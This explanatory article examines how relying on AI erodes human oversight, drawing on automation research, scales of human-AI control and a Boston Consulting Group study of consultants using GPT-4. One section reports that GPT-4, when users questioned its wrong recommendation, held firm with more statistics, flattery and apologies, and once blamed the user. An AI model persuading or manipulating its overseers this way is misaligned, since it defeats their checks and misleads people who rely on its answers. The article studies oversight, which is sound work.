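# Cognitive offloading to AI and the erosion of human oversight over time

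## What cognitive offloading and human oversight are

Cognitive offloading means shifting part of a mental task onto an external aid, such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI system, to reduce one's own effort. Human oversight means monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system's work, with the ability and the authority to do so. Many people now do both at once, letting an AI system draft a report or write code while keeping, at least nominally, the job of checking the result. Some researchers expect users to drift toward automation, from directing and checking the work to accepting it unexamined.

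Few studies follow the same people for long enough to see such a drift. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (Meng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) did, interviewing 37 diabetes patients in up to five rounds between 2017 and 2025. Most moved from finger-prick meters to wearable sensors and then to apps that predict blood sugar, and six ended up with pumps that adjust insulin automatically. In 2019 one patient, P24, would prick a finger again when the sensor's number did not match how P24 felt. By 2025 P24 found it tiring to think about the readings every day and had largely stopped. Another patient, P3, opened the app only when it sounded an alarm. Of the 29 patients who completed all five rounds, 19 moved roughly from comparing and verifying readings, to following the system's conclusions, to responding to alarms. Another seven had not reached the last stage, though four of them had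 got their sensors late. The remaining three had never shown much curiosity about the data.

These patients' devices took over more of the work during the same eight years, so the interviews cannot separate the effect of habit from the effect of better equipment. Patients also have less reason to prick a finger when the sensor is dependable. Most saw no danger in the change. But P15, who had severe hearing loss and whose device was at its lowest volume, took silence to mean that all was well and missed many alerts. P9 received an overdose of insulin when an automated pump malfunctioned, and afterwards went back to checking the data. When people delegate the thinking but remain responsible for checking it, does their checking decline, why, and does the decline matter?

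### Handing over the work and handing over the judgement

The standard definition of cognitive offloading comes from psychology. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, describe it as using physical action to change how much information a person must process to do a task, so that the task takes less thought. Their examples are everyday ones, such as tilting one's head to make sense of a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment.

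Offloading is often sensible because it frees attention for other tasks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported more planning during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, presumably because they were free to think about the emergency. But they reported planning less deeply in abnormal weather and similar conditions, where the autopilot was handling the problem itself.

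Whether cognitive offloading is harmful depends largely on which part of a task a person hands over. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) describe learners doing fractions with an AI assistant. A learner can ask how to approach a problem and then solve it, or ask for the complete answer and skip the practice. The researchers argue that offloading is not harmful in itself, but becomes harmful when learners hand over the work the exercise is meant to train.

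For oversight, the important distinction is between executing a task and judging its result. An analyst who has an AI system write a market summary and then checks its figures against the original filings has offloaded only the execution. An analyst who instead trusts the figures because the summary sounds confident has offloaded the judgement too. Users who hand over the whole task and accept the result, whom researchers call self-automators, offload both. One of the diabetes patients expressed this attitude when they asked Meng and colleagues, "How could I surpass a machine in understanding?"

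In practice the distinction can be unclear. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates people who form a judgement alongside a machine from people who form it *through* the machine. A radiologist who looks at the mammogram as well as the software's flags is judging alongside the machine. A surgeon who uses a digital overlay to see the organs beneath the tissue is judging through it, since the machine's picture is part of the surgeon's own picture of the situation. The analyst is in the surgeon's position if everything they know about the market comes from the summary. They may then read every line with care and still have no independent knowledge to check it against.

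### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. "Deliberate" here means that an organisation has assigned the role to somebody and trained that person for it. Much everyday oversight of AI does not meet that standard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that chatbot providers advise users to check important information. AI agents, which carry out several steps with tools such as running code, ask users to approve actions as they go, so people who only wanted a job done also have to oversee it.

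What would such a person need? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that the person can really change what the system does or what follows from it (a stop button that does not work fails this test);
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the task and the system to recognise a risk and a remedy;
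- self-control, meaning that the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk and will make the effort.

An overseer needs authority, knowledge, attention and a motive. An overseer also needs time, which affects the other requirements, since someone with a few seconds per decision may not be able to understand it or even to intervene. Motive is easy to overlook. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who must guard against unfair rankings and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict when the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Requiring a written report for every override could also weaken the motive to intervene, because an overseer who expects trouble explaining the override may let the output stand.

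A human is in the loop when a process cannot go forward without a person's contribution. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as such a contribution, however routine it has become. Oversight in their sense also requires that the person be prepared and able to intervene effectively, which an "approve" button alone does not ensure.

An attentive overseer who reads a sound output and rightly approves it leaves the same record as an inattentive one who approves it without checking, though the attentive overseer would have been more likely to catch an error. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. That is ultimately the right test, but when a system seldom errs, it may take many weeks to distinguish the two overseers this way.

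### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

More than forty years ago Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why good automation can leave people unfit to oversee it. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's remaining duties are to check that the machine is working properly and, when it isn't, to take over or call someone who can.

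Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and they then need to be more skilled and less burdened than average.

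Automation can also weaken operators' knowledge of the plant, because people readily recall what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

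Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The classic way to force attention was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge notes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." People can click through many of today's approval screens in the same way.

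Bainbridge thought the more serious irony concerned judgement. A company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what the operator should measure them against. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

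Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents. The part about practice applies readily, since a programmer who seldom writes code has fewer chances to maintain the skill of reading it critically. The half-hour limit applies less well because it concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas the supervisor of an agent faces more plans, tool calls and text than anyone can read as they arrive. Attention may fail in both situations, from boredom in the first and overload in the second. Many AI users also have an advantage that Bainbridge's operators lacked, since a draft report can wait until someone has read it.

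People do not always become passive when their work is automated. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process back to manual.

### Bias, complacency, being out of the loop, and trust

Writers on automation often run these four together, though a person can show any one of them without the others.

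*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a doctor might send a patient home because software rated a brain bleed as unlikely, even though the bleed is visible in the scan on the doctor's screen. That is an error of omission, a failure to act because the software raised no flag. Treating a healthy patient because the software wrongly flagged a bleed would be an error of commission.

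*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system because it has usually been right. For example, an accountant is complacent if she stops checking the invoices her software matches after a month without errors and answers e-mail instead, even if the next month has no errors either. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found complacency where other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They found that both experts and novices show complacency and automation bias. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented bias. Sterz and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about training that exposes people to a system's errors beforehand, though they acknowledge that the benefits of training seem inconsistent across studies. They also note that it is rational to pay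 less attention to a reliable system, which makes complacency hard to treat as just a character flaw.

The *out-of-the-loop problem* arises when someone moves from doing a task to watching it and loses track of its current state. They are then slow or clumsy when they need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues cite the experience of developers who supervise coding agents and become so unfamiliar with the code that they struggle to find and fix even simple faults. Such developers may be suspicious of the agent and willing to check it, but they have lost track of the code's current state.

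*Trust* is an attitude, a belief that the system will serve one's purposes, while the other three are matters of conduct or awareness. A patient can trust a glucose sensor and still test it now and then. Checking can also stop without any growth in trust. P17, another patient Meng and colleagues followed, stopped looking at the readings in 2023 because there were too many and looking at them did not help P17 judge. That fits a proposal that people stop checking when it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. A survey showing stable trust would therefore be poor evidence of stable oversight.

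### Three meanings of "erosion"

When people say that AI erodes human oversight, they may mean that users check less, check worse, or can no longer check, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

*Checking less* means looking less often or for less time, as P3 does by waiting for the alarm. Usage logs and repeated interviews can reveal it. It may be harmless, or even an improvement if the user has learned which outputs need checking. It is also the easiest of the three to reverse, as P9 showed after the overdose.

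*Checking worse* means that the person still looks but catches fewer errors. Bainbridge's log-keeper, who dutifully copies numbers, is a typical example. An investigator cannot detect this from logs, because the number of clicks and the time spent may stay the same. The investigator has to know where the errors are, usually by planting them, and count how many the person finds.

*Being unable to check* means that the person has lost the knowledge or skill, so more time, a warning or a bonus would not help them find the errors. Researchers can test for this by having the person work without the machine, ideally comparing the results with that person's earlier ones. The comparison distinguishes people who lost the ability from those who never had it. Meng and colleagues similarly separate 19 patients whose engagement declined from three who had shown little interest from the start, although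 both groups behaved much alike by 2025. A profession could also lose its ability to check without any member getting worse, if newcomers learn the work with the machine already doing it.

Checking less can lead to the other two, since each skipped check is also missed practice. How much and how quickly this happens are empirical questions, and a drop in the number of checks is not enough to answer them.

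## Scales that rank who decides, the human or the machine

Whether a person checks too little depends partly on how much of the decision was theirs to make. Engineers have ranked ways of dividing decisions between humans and machines since the 1970s, and AI researchers later added their own rankings. To compare these rankings, suppose a bank has an AI system read a small firm's accounts, estimate the chance of default on a €40,000 loan, and draft a letter refusing it. The letter goes out only when a loan officer clicks "approve".

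### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. Between these extremes, in the wording that later became standard, the computer takes over step by step:

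- at levels 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few of them, then a single recommendation, and the person chooses;
- at level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves;
- at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts;
- at level 7 it acts and always informs the person afterwards;
- at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to.

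The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for oversight, because it changes what happens when the person does nothing. The bank is at level 5, and would move to level 6 if its software sent letters after 24 hours unless the officer objected. If the officer fell ill for a week, no letters would go out at level 5, but at level 6 they would all be sent without review. From level 7 upwards, the officer could only find out about letters after they had been sent.

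But a single number leaves out a lot, because a job has several parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. In the bank's case, the software does all the gathering and analysis, the decision is at level 5, and the letter goes out automatically once the officer approves it. At another bank, the officer might read the accounts and use the software only for a recommendation. The decision would still be at level 5, but that officer would have independent knowledge to compare with the recommendation.

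The separation has some practical support. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that automating the decision tends to bring fewer benefits and more problems than automating the other three functions. Automated information gathering can even improve people's awareness of the situation. But in the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people recovered worse from automation failures when the automation had taken over the last function, carrying out the task.

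Irons and colleagues also report a long-standing objection that levels of automation leave out how the person and the machine work together. An officer who questions the software for half an hour and one who glances at its recommendation may both be at level 4. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents more often use the terms human in, on or out of the loop. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, a human in the loop influences every decision cycle. A human on the loop watches and intervenes when necessary, as with industrial robots. Designers leave the human out of the loop when people lack the expertise or react too slowly, as with collision detection. This use of "out of the loop" describes a system's design and differs from the out-of-the-loop problem,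 which can affect even someone whose approval the system formally requires.

The "loop" in "human in the loop" originally meant a real circuit. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point to an early diagram by Sheridan in which signals run from a sensor to a controller and instructions run back to a motor, with a longer path that includes a human operator. They argue that a decision system has no such return path, because information about a loan applicant arrives from many places and the decision does not normally flow back to those sources. The phrase also has several meanings. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the human prevents harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action; and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. The loan officer's one click could serve all three purposes if the bank also used it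 to retrain the software.

Baum and Laux give the terms a stricter meaning. A human is on the loop if the process ordinarily produces a decision without them, but they could prevent, change or override it. The officer is in the loop when the letter needs approval, and on the loop when it goes out unless the officer objects. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) explains that Baum and Laux regard this as a difference in kind, not degree, and count human oversight as a way of being on the loop. The officer whose click completes the decision is part of the process, so someone else may have to oversee the officer and the software together.

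Other writers use the same terms as levels on a scale. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) recommends a human in the loop for high and medium risks and a human on the loop for low ones. Many practitioners expect to move from the first to the second as they gain experience. An interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), speaking about the energy industry, wanted to start with humans in the loop and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. An interviewee in defence surveillance could not expect to do this, because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

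Such a release is a deliberate decision that somebody can defend. If the bank moves to the 24-hour rule after a year of testing, its officers will check less because the bank judged that they could. In a drift, by contrast, the rule stays the same and the officers gradually stop reading.

### Roles for the user of an AI agent

AI agents are harder to place on these scales because they work through many steps, and a user may be closely involved in some and absent from others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by which of five roles they leave to the user. It illustrates each role with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

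An *operator* plans the work and asks the agent for help, such as search terms or a summary. A *collaborator* shares the plan with the agent, can edit its work directly and can take over at any time. A *consultant* comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions, but has to ask the agent to make changes. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs something, such as a password or permission for a consequential action. An *observer* can read the activity log, but their only control is an emergency off-switch.

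The model, the tools and the computer are the same in all five versions. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Users may lose control because a developer chose a different design, even if their habits have not changed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to sort companies' agents by risk, with stricter controls at the higher levels.

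Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. A tester first runs the agent without help, then adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent succeeds often enough. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to finish the job. A user might need to be more involved than that to catch its mistakes.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares this scale, which names the person's role, with an older one that names the AI's. "Consultant" therefore means the machine giving advice on the older scale and the person whom the machine consults on the newer one. Users can also be unsure of their role. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues, who found that some people using agents misunderstood when they needed to take over.

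The bank's loan officer is an approver. Under the 24-hour rule, the officer would not fit any of the roles well, because an approver has to give permission and an observer can stop a single letter only by switching everything off.

### Matching the AI's role to the task

The scales so far describe arrangements without recommending one. In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) propose choosing the arrangement according to the task. They start from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was better.

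Afroogh and colleagues then sort tasks by complexity and by risk, meaning the consequences of an error. An *autonomous* AI suits simple, low-risk tasks such as approving routine requests for time off. An *assistive* AI shares the work on tasks in the middle, and people make the decisions at set points. An *adversarial* AI suits tasks that are both risky and complex, such as a difficult medical diagnosis. The person leads, and the AI looks for weaknesses in the person's reasoning.

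In the adversarial role, the loan officer reaches a view first and the software challenges it, which reverses the usual arrangement of a machine proposing and a person checking. Which role suits the €40,000 loan depends largely on how one rates the risk. Afroogh and colleagues rate basic financial transactions as intermediate risk and low complexity, and financial auditing as high risk and moderate complexity. A business loan lies between the two, so assistive AI seems to fit, with the officer making the decision. A large loan to an unusual firm might call for adversarial AI. A bank could easily rate the risk by its own possible loss, although a wrongful refusal may be far more serious for the applicant.

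The framework has had little testing, and Afroogh and colleagues call for validation in particular professions and for studies over time. They see no justification for leaving AI out entirely, yet they recommend avoiding it for medical patients at intermediate risk whose cases are highly uncertain. They also consider it an advantage that people can delegate more as they grow comfortable with AI, but that comfort may come from good experience with the system or from not having noticed its errors.

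### Measuring amplification and delegation

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, classify a partnership by its results. In *amplification*, a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, and the person's own ability does not decline. In *delegation*, the person progressively hands the reasoning to the AI. Let H be the person's performance alone, A the AI's alone, and T that of the two together. The main measures are then:

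- Cognitive Amplification Index = (T − max(H, A)) / max(H, A)
- Dependency Ratio = A / T
- Human Reliance Index = 1 − A / T
- Human Cognitive Drift Rate = (later H − earlier H) / time elapsed

In Di Santi and Florida's example, an operator diagnoses faults correctly 70% of the time, the AI 80%, and the two together 92%. The amplification index is 0.12/0.80, or 0.15, so the pair does better than the AI alone. The dependency ratio is 0.80/0.92, or about 0.87. Di Santi and Florida treat a ratio between 0.5 and 0.8 as balanced and one between 0.8 and 1 as dominated by the AI, so this pair counts as at risk of delegation despite its better results.

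But the dependency ratio adds no information to the amplification index when the AI alone is better than the person alone, because the index is then 1 divided by the ratio, minus 1. The thresholds also become hard to meet as AI improves. If the AI is right 80% of the time, even a pair that never made a mistake would have a ratio of 0.8, at the edge of "balanced". With a more accurate AI, every pair would count as dominated by it, however much the person contributed.

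The drift rate is more useful for assessing oversight because it requires regular tests of the person with the AI switched off. Suppose the bank's officers judge 78% of test cases correctly alone, the software 84%, and the two together 82%. The amplification index is about −0.02 and the dependency ratio about 1.02, so the officers are making the software's decisions slightly worse on average. If their unaided score falls to 74% over two years, the drift rate is −2 percentage points a year. Before attributing the fall to the software, the bank would need to compare these officers with others who had worked without it. The bank would also have trouble scoring real refusals, because it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

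Di Santi and Florida have tested the measures only in a computer simulation. Simulated workers used AI always, never or half the time, and no group outperformed the better of human or AI alone, even when the researchers removed all loss of skill from disuse. Gains appeared only after they added a term that let human skill improve the assisted result, so the finding is more about the model than about people. The simulation also assumed that workers learn almost fifty times faster without AI than with it, so it is not evidence of how quickly real skills fade.

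### Where the classifications disagree

| Classification | Officer must approve the letter | Letter goes out after 24 hours unless the officer objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| Four functions | Gathering and analysis automated, decision at level 5 | The same, with the decision at level 6 |
| Loop, as Baum and Laux define it | In the loop | On the loop |
| User roles for agents | Approver | Between approver and observer |
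| Task-driven framework | Suitable only if the officer really makes the decision | Suitable at most for simple, low-risk loans |
| Amplification and delegation | Depends on test results | Depends on test results |

On the ten-level scale, compulsory approval leaves the officer with more control than a veto does. Baum and Laux would still look for oversight in the veto, because only an officer with a veto stands outside the process and corrects it. The sharpest disagreement is over whether the officer should be involved at all. Given the scores above, the bank would decide more loans correctly without one. Afroogh and colleagues reply that keeping a person involved in high-risk work may still be worthwhile, even when the AI is better on average, if the person prevents rare but very serious errors.

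Another limitation of most of these classifications is that they describe the role the system assigns, not how carefully anyone performs it. An officer who spends twenty minutes with the firm's accounts before approving the refusal and one who approves it in four seconds would both be classified as level 5, as in the loop, and as approvers. Baum and Laux acknowledge that their causal definitions do not cover the value of watching closely and deliberately not intervening. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers as an open problem.

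How carefully people work can vary with the quality of the AI, even when their role stays the same. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites a recruiting experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. The experimenters called this "falling asleep at the wheel." It also matters when a reviewer sees the AI's verdict. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a reviewer who reads it before forming a view is no longer an independent check.

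Di Santi and Florida's measures come closer to actual conduct because they use results. But an officer with excellent unaided scores may still click through the day's letters without reading them. Detecting that requires observing people at work, as researchers did when they sorted 244 consultants by how much control each kept over a task done with AI.

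## How 244 consultants divided their work with AI

The terms *centaur* and *cyborg* for AI users come from an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). A centaur divides the work clearly between human and AI, like the mythical creature that is part human and part horse. A cyborg mixes the two, for example by "initiating a sentence for the AI to complete" (quoted from the paper by the blog I'd Rather Be Writing). The journal version, published under the same title (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), leaves both terms out of its main text and refers readers to a separate paper, *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (Randazzo and colleagues, December 2025). That paper adds a third type, the self-automator, who hands the whole task to the AI.

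### A task that defeats copying and pasting

Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 BCG consultants to one of two kinds of work. About half developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to a press release. The others advised the chief executive of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. Within each half, some consultants worked without AI, some could use GPT-4 through a chat window, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

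On the shoe tasks, AI users completed 12.2% more of the work, finished it 25.1% faster, and received grades about 32% higher. On the brand task, AI made consultants less accurate. Without it, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the prompting material.

The "jagged frontier" of the title is the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it hurts. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it, so users can't judge by a question's apparent difficulty whether the answer needs checking. Good results on one task may also make them complacent about the next.

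The researchers designed the brand task to be hard for GPT-4, revising it over several rounds of testing until the model could not easily solve it when someone simply pasted in the instructions and materials. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data that looked complete, plus notes from interviews with company insiders. The notes contained details that changed what the figures implied, so consultants had to combine the two to find the right brand. Each consultant then wrote a memo to the chief executive that named a brand and suggested ways to improve it.

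The consultants had reason to try, because an honest effort earned them a credit towards their annual bonus. The bottom 5% lost the credit, and supervisors heard how well the top 20% had performed. Finishing faster earned them nothing, since BCG does not count hours in its evaluations when work is on time.

Randazzo and colleagues studied 244 consultants who did this task with GPT-4. The two AI groups in the brand experiment also total 244 people, 125 with the prompting material and 119 without it.

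### Two questions and an empty cell

According to Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, the chat platform recorded and time-stamped what each consultant typed and what GPT-4 returned, and the consultants took part in follow-up interviews. The logs contained nearly 5,000 interactions, or about 20 per person. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) explain that they classified the consultants by who selects what needs to be done and who identifies how to do it.

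| | Human identifies how | AI has much or all of the control over how |
|---|---|---|
| Human selects what | Centaur, 14% | Cyborg, 60% |
| AI selects what | Nobody | Self-automator, 27% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

"What" refers to the steps within the assignment, since everyone had the same assignment. A centaur decides that the brands' growth rates matter and calculates them. A cyborg also decides that they matter, but may let GPT-4 choose the method and do the calculation. A self-automator leaves GPT-4 to determine whether growth rates matter.

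A consultant in the empty cell would have asked GPT-4 which analyses to run and then run them without its help. Candelon and colleagues infer that professionals who give up control over what to work on tend to give up control over how to do it too. But the cell may be empty only because the experiment used a chatbot and a short written task. GPT-4 could attempt the analyses as readily as it could list them, so a consultant who had already asked for the list had little reason to do the rest alone. In other settings, people do let software choose the work and then do it themselves, as taxi drivers do when dispatch software picks their next passenger.

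The centaurs' conversations were brief and specific. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one consultant who asked GPT-4 how to calculate an industry's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then applied the formula in Excel. Others asked for general information about the industry or had GPT-4 polish text they had written. Some had ethical concerns about taking credit for AI-generated work.

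Cyborgs had longer conversations with GPT-4. This reconstructed example combines practices that the researchers describe. A consultant tells GPT-4 to act as an expert in retail strategy and has it compare the brands' sales, then their profits. GPT-4 recommends the first brand. The consultant objects that an interview with a manager seems to support the second, pastes in the passage and asks for a new comparison. After two more rounds, the consultant asks for a draft memo, rewrites the opening and has GPT-4 strengthen the ending. By then it would be hard to tell how much of the memo's argument came from the consultant and how much from GPT-4.

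A self-automator needed only one or two prompts. Typically, the consultant pasted in the instructions, the spreadsheet data and the interview notes, asked for the memo, and submitted what came back. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that 44% of self-automators changed nothing in GPT-4's output, and the rest made only superficial edits. So about 29 people, or 12% of the consultants in the study, handed in a recommendation for a chief executive exactly as GPT-4 had written it.

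All 244 consultants had the same tool and the same formal power to reject its output, and records of the final result would not show well how differently they worked. Candelon and colleagues point out that a self-automator who accepts a first draft and a cyborg who accepts a draft after many revisions can look identical in a company's data on acceptance rates.

### Which consultants were right, and which were convincing

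Centaurs recommended the correct brand most often, ahead of cyborgs and self-automators. Candelon and colleagues report only this ranking, not percentages for each group, but the totals in the brand experiment allow an estimate for the other two groups combined. About 159 of the 244 AI users (65%) were right, and roughly 34 of the 244 were centaurs. The other 210 were right about 60% of the time if every centaur was right, and at most 65% of the time because centaurs did best. Cyborgs and self-automators together therefore did some 20 to 25 percentage points worse than consultants who had no AI.

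Centaurs could have scored anywhere from just above 65% to 100%. They may have matched the 84.5% of the group without AI, or AI may have lowered their scores too, but by less. The ranking alone does not show that the centaurs' method is safe.

The ranking also comes from a task on which GPT-4 tended to be wrong. Any habit that brought a consultant's answer closer to GPT-4's was bound to reduce accuracy here, though the same habit might have done no harm on the shoe tasks. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard accepts that handing over the whole job can be efficient when the work is routine or well within the AI's abilities. The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and models have improved a great deal since. If a current model solved the brand case from a single prompt, self-automators would score as well as anybody. But they still would not have checked the answer, and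 they would be just as vulnerable on the next case that the model got wrong.

Walsh reports that cyborgs and centaurs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and that self-automators lagged behind both. So the cyborgs' long exchanges made their memos more convincing, but not as accurate as the centaurs'.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues give figures for AI users as a whole. Graders who did not know the right brand scored each memo's coherence and persuasiveness from 1 to 10. Memos averaged 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4, and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the prompting material. Memos that recommended the wrong brand averaged 5.3 without AI and roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points more with it, which put them above the average of about 6 for correct memos written without AI. The estimate of this gain is rough because only about 20 of the consultants without AI chose the wrong brand.

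In a real company, the chief executive who reads a consultant's memo is also supposed to check its recommendation. A chief executive who judged these memos by the quality of their argument would often have preferred a wrong recommendation written with AI to a right one written without it.

### Asking the AI to check its own answer

Cyborgs checked GPT-4's work more than self-automators did. They challenged its answers, pointed out contradictions and asked it to review its own work. But Candelon and colleagues found that GPT-4's confident justifications sometimes convinced cyborgs of a wrong answer.

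A companion study, described in Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, examined how this happened by analysing 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's recommendation on a similar brand task. When a consultant questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and comparisons to support it. If the consultant pressed further, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. One reply agreed with the consultant ("You are correct in your assessment"). Another apologised for the confusion but then blamed the consultant, because "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

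*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) links the same finding to 244 BCG consultants, so the 72 were probably the members of that group who tried to validate GPT-4's output in the chat. If so, fewer than a third of the consultants did this. Others may have checked the output elsewhere, as the centaur with the Excel sheet could have.

Suppose a consultant asks GPT-4 whether it is sure about the first brand, and it replies with a table of growth rates from the spreadsheet. Every number in the table may be correct. But the mistake was overlooking the interviews, and the consultant cannot find it by looking at more figures from the spreadsheet. The consultant has learned only that GPT-4 can produce more arguments for its first conclusion, even though the question was sensible and the detailed answer feels like a completed check. Rereading the interview notes would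 have been slower, but it could have revealed something GPT-4 left out.

This is a milder version of the position of the surgeon in Baum and Laux's example, who relies on the machine for information about the situation. It is milder because the consultants could have opened the original documents at any time.

In Walsh's account of the persuasion study, Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concludes that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." That goes well beyond the evidence. The study tested one model, now more than three years old, on a task the researchers chose because the model handled it badly, and it did not examine people who had a second source of information. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a model's defence of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. A model that changed its answer after every objection would be no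 better as a check, because it would abandon correct answers too.

### What the consultants learned

Randazzo and colleagues concluded that centaurs deepened their knowledge of business analysis ("upskilling"), while cyborgs learned how to work with AI, including how to prompt it and when to push back ("newskilling"). Self-automators gained neither kind of skill ("no skilling").

The evidence for these gains is indirect, consisting of what consultants typed during the task and told interviewers afterwards. A centaur who asks "What's the formula for compound annual growth rate?" and then uses the formula has plausibly learned it, or at least refreshed their memory of it. But the three published summaries mention no test of what consultants could do without AI after the task. Everybody did analyse the company's sales channels without AI, but that was before the brand task. Without a second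 unaided exercise afterwards, we can't calculate a change in unaided ability, such as the drift rate that Di Santi and Florida propose.

The summaries also differ on what happened to cyborgs' knowledge of their own field. Candelon and colleagues write that cyborgs "maintained their domain expertise" by staying engaged, and the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard agrees. Walsh writes that they "gained little" of it, and quotes Kellogg, another of the researchers, who said that cyborgs were not improving their domain expertise as centaurs were. The two versions are compatible, since a person can keep a skill without adding to it. But a manager who read only the first might encourage everybody to work as a cyborg, without worrying about junior staff who still have the basics to learn.

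"Maintained" is a weak finding for a task this short. Consultants with AI spent about half an hour on it, which is too little time to forget how to analyse a business. The self-automators' lack of progress is therefore not deskilling, because they didn't lose an ability they once had. They missed one opportunity to practise. If they missed most such opportunities for several years, the loss could be serious, especially for people at the start of their careers, as these consultants were. That is a reasonable concern, but a study of one short task cannot confirm it.

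### From one task to a drift

Dell'Acqua and colleagues assigned access to AI at random, so they can conclude that access caused the fall in accuracy on the brand task. But the consultants themselves chose among the three ways of working, and their choices may reflect differences that already existed between them.

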